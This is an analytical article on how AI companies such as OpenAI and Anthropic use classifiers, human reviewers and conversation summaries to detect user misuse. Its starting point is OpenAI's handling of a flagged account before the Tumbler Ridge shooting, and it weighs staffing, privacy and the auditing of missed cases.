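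Additional reviewers could also re-examine old cases. OpenAI wrote in February that it had begun refining its referral criteria with experts "several months ago". When Global News asked when the changes took effect, OpenAI didn't answer. If they took effect before the shooting, the June case would have qualified for a referral for some time beforehand, but nobody had reopened it. According to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*, Solomon asked Altman to apply the new rules to earlier cases. Engadget could not establish whether OpenAI had agreed.

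No one can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings, though British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that it could have. The police already knew the user and had once taken guns from the home, so they might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously than the company took its own flag.

### What is known about automated monitoring

The developers have published many examples of misuse they caught, but these can't show how much they missed. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and the autumn of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The company said in its threat report that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of "isolated model interactions". This should reduce false alarms, since people often ask an odd question but rarely keep asking them for a month. However,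 the software can recognise a pattern only after some of the misuse has happened.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to espionage. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't a sample of ordinary misuse, but they give an idea of how fast a reviewer would have to be. In one intrusion, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A person who opened the flag the next morning could help ban the attackers, but only software could act fast enough to stop the theft.

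The same cases are evidence that automated monitoring can be slow. Thieves used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key was for Claude, as seems likely, neither Anthropic's software nor its staff stopped them during that time. Anthropic also says that one espionage group, which used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, had more than 20 targets.

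The model's refusals are another automated safeguard, and they fail often enough to matter. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models, according to *Southport Inquiry*. That article is the news aggregator HeadTopics' account of a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. An answer can still be safe, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discuss violence without giving operational details. A monitor can also flag a request that the model answers.

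### Summaries instead of conversations

Software can also summarize conversations, as Anthropic's monitoring does for some kinds of misuse. If reviewers spent ten seconds reading a summary instead of 90 seconds reading a three-exchange conversation, 1,000 of them could cover 2.16 million conversations a day. That is about 1 in 390 of ChatGPT's estimated conversations, nine times the share they could read in full.

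Summaries also offer some privacy, because reviewers need not see names or the user's exact words. But reviewers can't notice what the software left out. If a summary of a long chat about school stress omits the one sentence about a gun, the reviewer will dismiss the chat. To find the error rate, people would have to compare summaries with the original conversations. They would have to include conversations already known to be dangerous, because a random sample would contain almost none.

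OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries for a different purpose, to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far, they cover self-harm and harm to others. In internal tests, OpenAI found that replies in everyday chats were about as good with the summaries as without them. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but a test on everyday chats can't measure how often a summary misses a warning sign.

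### Is there an alternative?

The case for AI monitoring is mainly arithmetic. Reading all of ChatGPT's messages would take millions of people, and random reading finds almost no rare cases, so software has to choose what reviewers see. OpenAI says it uses automated detection because it needs to identify concerning activity "at scale". Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of public policy in Britain, made a similar argument about reporting to the police to the same British inquiry. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports him saying that YouTube removes so much hate speech that reporting every instance would be impractical.

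The volume of traffic is a good reason to let software select cases for review, but a weak reason to let it decide them. At the 0.001% false-alarm rate in the example, a system that sent every flag to the police without human review would make 25,000 false reports a day. OpenAI made just over two referrals a day in the third quarter of 2026. Unless the software is far more precise than in the example, people have to rule out most of the false alarms.

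Developers also partly choose how much traffic they handle. A developer could let in new users more slowly, or hold back features until it had the staff to deal with their misuse. It could also check identities, which would make it harder for a banned user to return with a second account. OpenAI's new rules for teenagers take a similar approach by limiting what one group of users gets. The objection to identity checks is that they would require hundreds of millions of people to hand over documents because of what a very small number might do. They would also do nothing about someone whose first account was never flagged.

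Hiring is the simplest alternative, and at the wages estimated earlier OpenAI could afford thousands more reviewers. They would be most useful if the company also lowered its flagging thresholds. Otherwise they would mostly read the same flags more carefully, which has some value in cases as difficult as Tumbler Ridge.

Some critics care more about who sets the rules than about the number of reviewers. Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues for enforceable duties because OpenAI's promises are voluntary. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". A legal threshold would have been more relevant to the June 2025 decision than a bigger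 team. But it could push companies to report more doubtful cases to protect themselves, leaving the police to sort real threats from false alarms.

### Privacy

Having employees read more conversations would do some harm. The 1.2 million people a week who may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT are telling it things they might not tell anyone else. If they knew that an employee would probably read the conversation, some would stop, including some whom the chatbot might have persuaded to call a crisis line. A classifier that scores a message and then discards it is less intrusive, though a mistaken score can still lead to a lost account or a police visit.

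OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, because privacy can also be a reason to keep embarrassing records secret. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague" and noted that the province itself opposed sealing the logs. The general concern could still be valid, because the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong differs from that of a dead user whose chats are evidence in a lawsuit.

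Review conflicts least with privacy when it is limited to flagged cases. If a classifier's flags are reasonably precise, reviewers can concentrate on people who may be in danger and leave almost everyone else's messages unread, so better software reduces both the intrusion and the workload. Random sampling intrudes on people who have given no cause for concern, but a sample of 10,000 messages from a billion users affects very few of them, and reviewers don't need to know who they are.

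### Checking the software

A company that relies on software to choose cases still needs people to check the software because, as OpenAI writes in its description of human review, automated systems may pick up a signal without "fully capturing intent or nuance". Checking a sample of flags takes little staff time. If staff judge 1,000 flags and find that 90 are correct, the classifier's precision is probably between 7% and 11%. At five minutes per flag, this takes 14 reviewers one day.

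Measuring what the classifier misses is much harder. Suppose it catches only half of the 2,500 dangerous messages. The other 1,250 would be hidden among 2.5 billion messages, or one in every 2 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would have to read about 6 million randomly chosen unflagged messages, which would take 1,000 reviewers more than eight days. Finding 50 would take them over four months.

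Staff can do better by reading messages that scored just below the threshold. If half of the missed messages were among the 250,000 with the next-highest scores, one in 400 of those would be dangerous. Fourteen people could read 10,000 of them in a day and find about 25 dangerous ones. The company would then know that its threshold was too high, and roughly how many extra messages a lower one would flag. But this method can't find dangerous messages that the software scores very low.

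For those, a company can write test conversations and see whether the software flags them, but it will only test for dangers it has thought of. It can also learn from cases discovered in other ways, as OpenAI did with the second account. Each such case is worth tracing to find out whether the classifier missed it, which calls for better software, or a person dismissed it, which calls for better review.

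Human judgement is an imperfect standard for these checks. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is dangerous is a different task, but it is unlikely to be easier. An auditor who disagrees with the classifier may be wrong, so difficult cases need more than one reader.

In March 2026 Solomon said that he and Altman had discussed bringing Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into the review of high-risk cases. If the experts see only the cases OpenAI's system has flagged, they can check its decisions about those users but will learn nothing about the users it missed.
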